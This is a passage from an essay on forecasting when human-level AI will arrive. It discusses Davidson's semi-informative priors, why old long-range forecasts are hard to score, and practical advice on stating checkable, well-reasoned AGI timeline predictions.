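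Davidson uses an OpenAI finding to convert growth in computing into equivalent growth in research. OpenAI found that better methods cut the computing needed for one image-recognition task 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings, and he estimates that total AI research doubled over the same period. He therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing. Even at that rate, computing grows so fast that the estimate for 2036 rises to about 10%. The rest of the increase to 15% comes from speculative comparisons with the human brain and evolution, mostly because one of them starts the count very late.

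Davidson's overall estimate combines the three kinds of trial and keeps a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible. It gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He also calculated that the chance should fall to 4.6% if there was still no AGI by 2025. There wasn't by his definition, so 4.6% is the figure to use now.

Some of his inputs are now out of date. He assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million in a cautious case and $100 billion in an aggressive one, but companies had reached the cautious figure by about 2023. When spending grows that fast, researchers get through more trials each year, which adds to the count of past failures but also to the number of future chances to succeed.

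The starting year deserves more argument than it usually gets. Davidson considers 2000 because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then. If Moravec was right that the founders' computers were far too slow, their failures are weak evidence about what researchers can do now. Under Laplace's rule, counting from 2000 raises the chance of human-level AI in the next ten years from 12% to 27%. With Davidson's 1 in 300, it rises only from 2.6% to 3.0%, because past failures barely lower an estimate that starts so low.

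A sceptic might prefer to start much earlier, because people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times. But progress was very slow then, so if each year counts in proportion to economic growth, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 adds only about 220 trials.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* rejected the method, writing that a "first trial" for AGI isn't clear-cut and has no sensible probability, and that the result is "useless". The commenter is right that trying to build AGI in 1956 was not a discrete trial like a coin toss. Davidson accepts this, and argues that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might need. As a check, he built models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so that success is very unlikely at first. After a few decades, the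 yearly chance of success in these models was within a factor of two of the chance in his simpler model.

A bigger problem is that Davidson deliberately left out how close AI systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. In 2026 it could easily make them too low, since the person in isolation, who has heard only "not yet" for seventy years, wouldn't know that machines can hold a conversation or write software. His 4.6% is a reasonable starting point, but a forecast should also take today's systems into account.

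### Why old forecasts can't set the discount

Another approach would be to measure how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead have been, and adjust a new AI date accordingly. Muehlhauser looked for such a record in Open Philanthropy's study of old forecasts, but concluded that it was hard to learn much from them because most were too vague to score or came without a stated confidence.

Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over by 2000. Researchers whom Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the actual number, but the two figures differed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

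Muehlhauser also found little sign that anyone had planned to check whether the forecasts came true, and as far as he could tell, the forecasters in even the best-known long-range studies never did. Few studies had several people or methods forecast the same things, and few included a simple baseline for comparison, such as extending the existing trend.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to avoiding these problems. He asked experts political and economic questions with fixed answers, some looking 25 years ahead, so that he could compare the experts with random guessing. People often cite his finding that accuracy fell towards chance after about five years, though Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than he had assumed. Sempere reports that experts forecasting slow-moving matters 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07 (0 is perfect). But if only 8% of the events happened, someone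 who gave each one an 8% chance would have done about as well.

### How to give a date that others can use

Since nobody has a reliable discount to apply afterwards, forecasters should say at the start what would settle the question. Armstrong and colleagues mention a prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, but a reader has to study the paper to work out what would count as one. Sempere writes that his colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of human-level AGI precise enough to forecast. Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers, though he admits this costs more and can be dull for the forecasters.

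A range of dates with probabilities is better than a single year, as Legg showed in 2009. Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth proposal would have been ideal if its organisers had added that some parts might be hard. They also recommend writing down the hidden assumptions behind a forecast, which usually widens the range, because the forecast doesn't cover futures where an assumption fails.

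Early checkpoints provide some of the feedback that long forecasts lack. Armstrong and colleagues advise linking long-range predictions to something observable in the near future, and treating a forecaster's success on the near-term predictions as evidence about the long-range ones. Not every forecaster can do this. Sempere points to discussions in late 2021 involving MIRI, whose researchers had strong views about where AI would end up. The discussions didn't lead to a string of large bets, apparently because those views implied too little about the next few years.

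Forecasters should write down why when they change a date. Dan Luu's review of futurists, which Sempere quotes, found that the poor predictors showed no sign of seriously examining their past errors, while the better ones tended to have a record of learning from theirs. Forecasters can't rely on memory instead because, as Armstrong and colleagues warn, people unconsciously edit their memories and come to believe they were right all along. A reason written beside each new date for Cyc would have made it easier to tell whether Lenat had learned something or had just run out of time.

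Davidson's main advice is to start from a reference class, comparing a project with several groups of similar ones. He came to distrust priors like Laplace's, which people choose for their simplicity. His example is someone who sees a month-old building and guesses that it will stand for another month, when most buildings last far longer.

Choosing the comparison group is the hard part. Armstrong and colleagues cite evidence that the outside view improves accuracy in some fields, but note that people rarely justify their choice of comparison. In their reading, the Dartmouth organisers were also taking an outside view, since they expected to solve AI because they had solved many problems that looked like it. Dreyfus compared AI with its own earlier disappointments and was right about the next few years. Neither comparison was obviously correct at the time, which is a good reason to use several.

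Finally, a date for human-level AI should not depend entirely on the forecaster's favourite way of building it, as Lenat's did. Armstrong and colleagues treat a date and a plan as different kinds of prediction, since a plan is only a prediction of what will happen if somebody carries it out. Luu found that people who applied one big idea to everything generally predicted badly, even when the idea was correct. Sempere adds that observers in general, and MIRI in particular, failed to foresee the rise of large language models, so a forecaster should leave some probability for methods nobody has thought of yet.

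A forecaster can give separate probabilities for her own method and for the alternatives. Suppose she thinks her method has a 30% chance of producing human-level AI by 2040, and that if it doesn't, something else has a 20% chance of doing so by then. Her overall estimate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%. If her method turns out to be a dead end, she should lower that estimate to 20% rather than zero.
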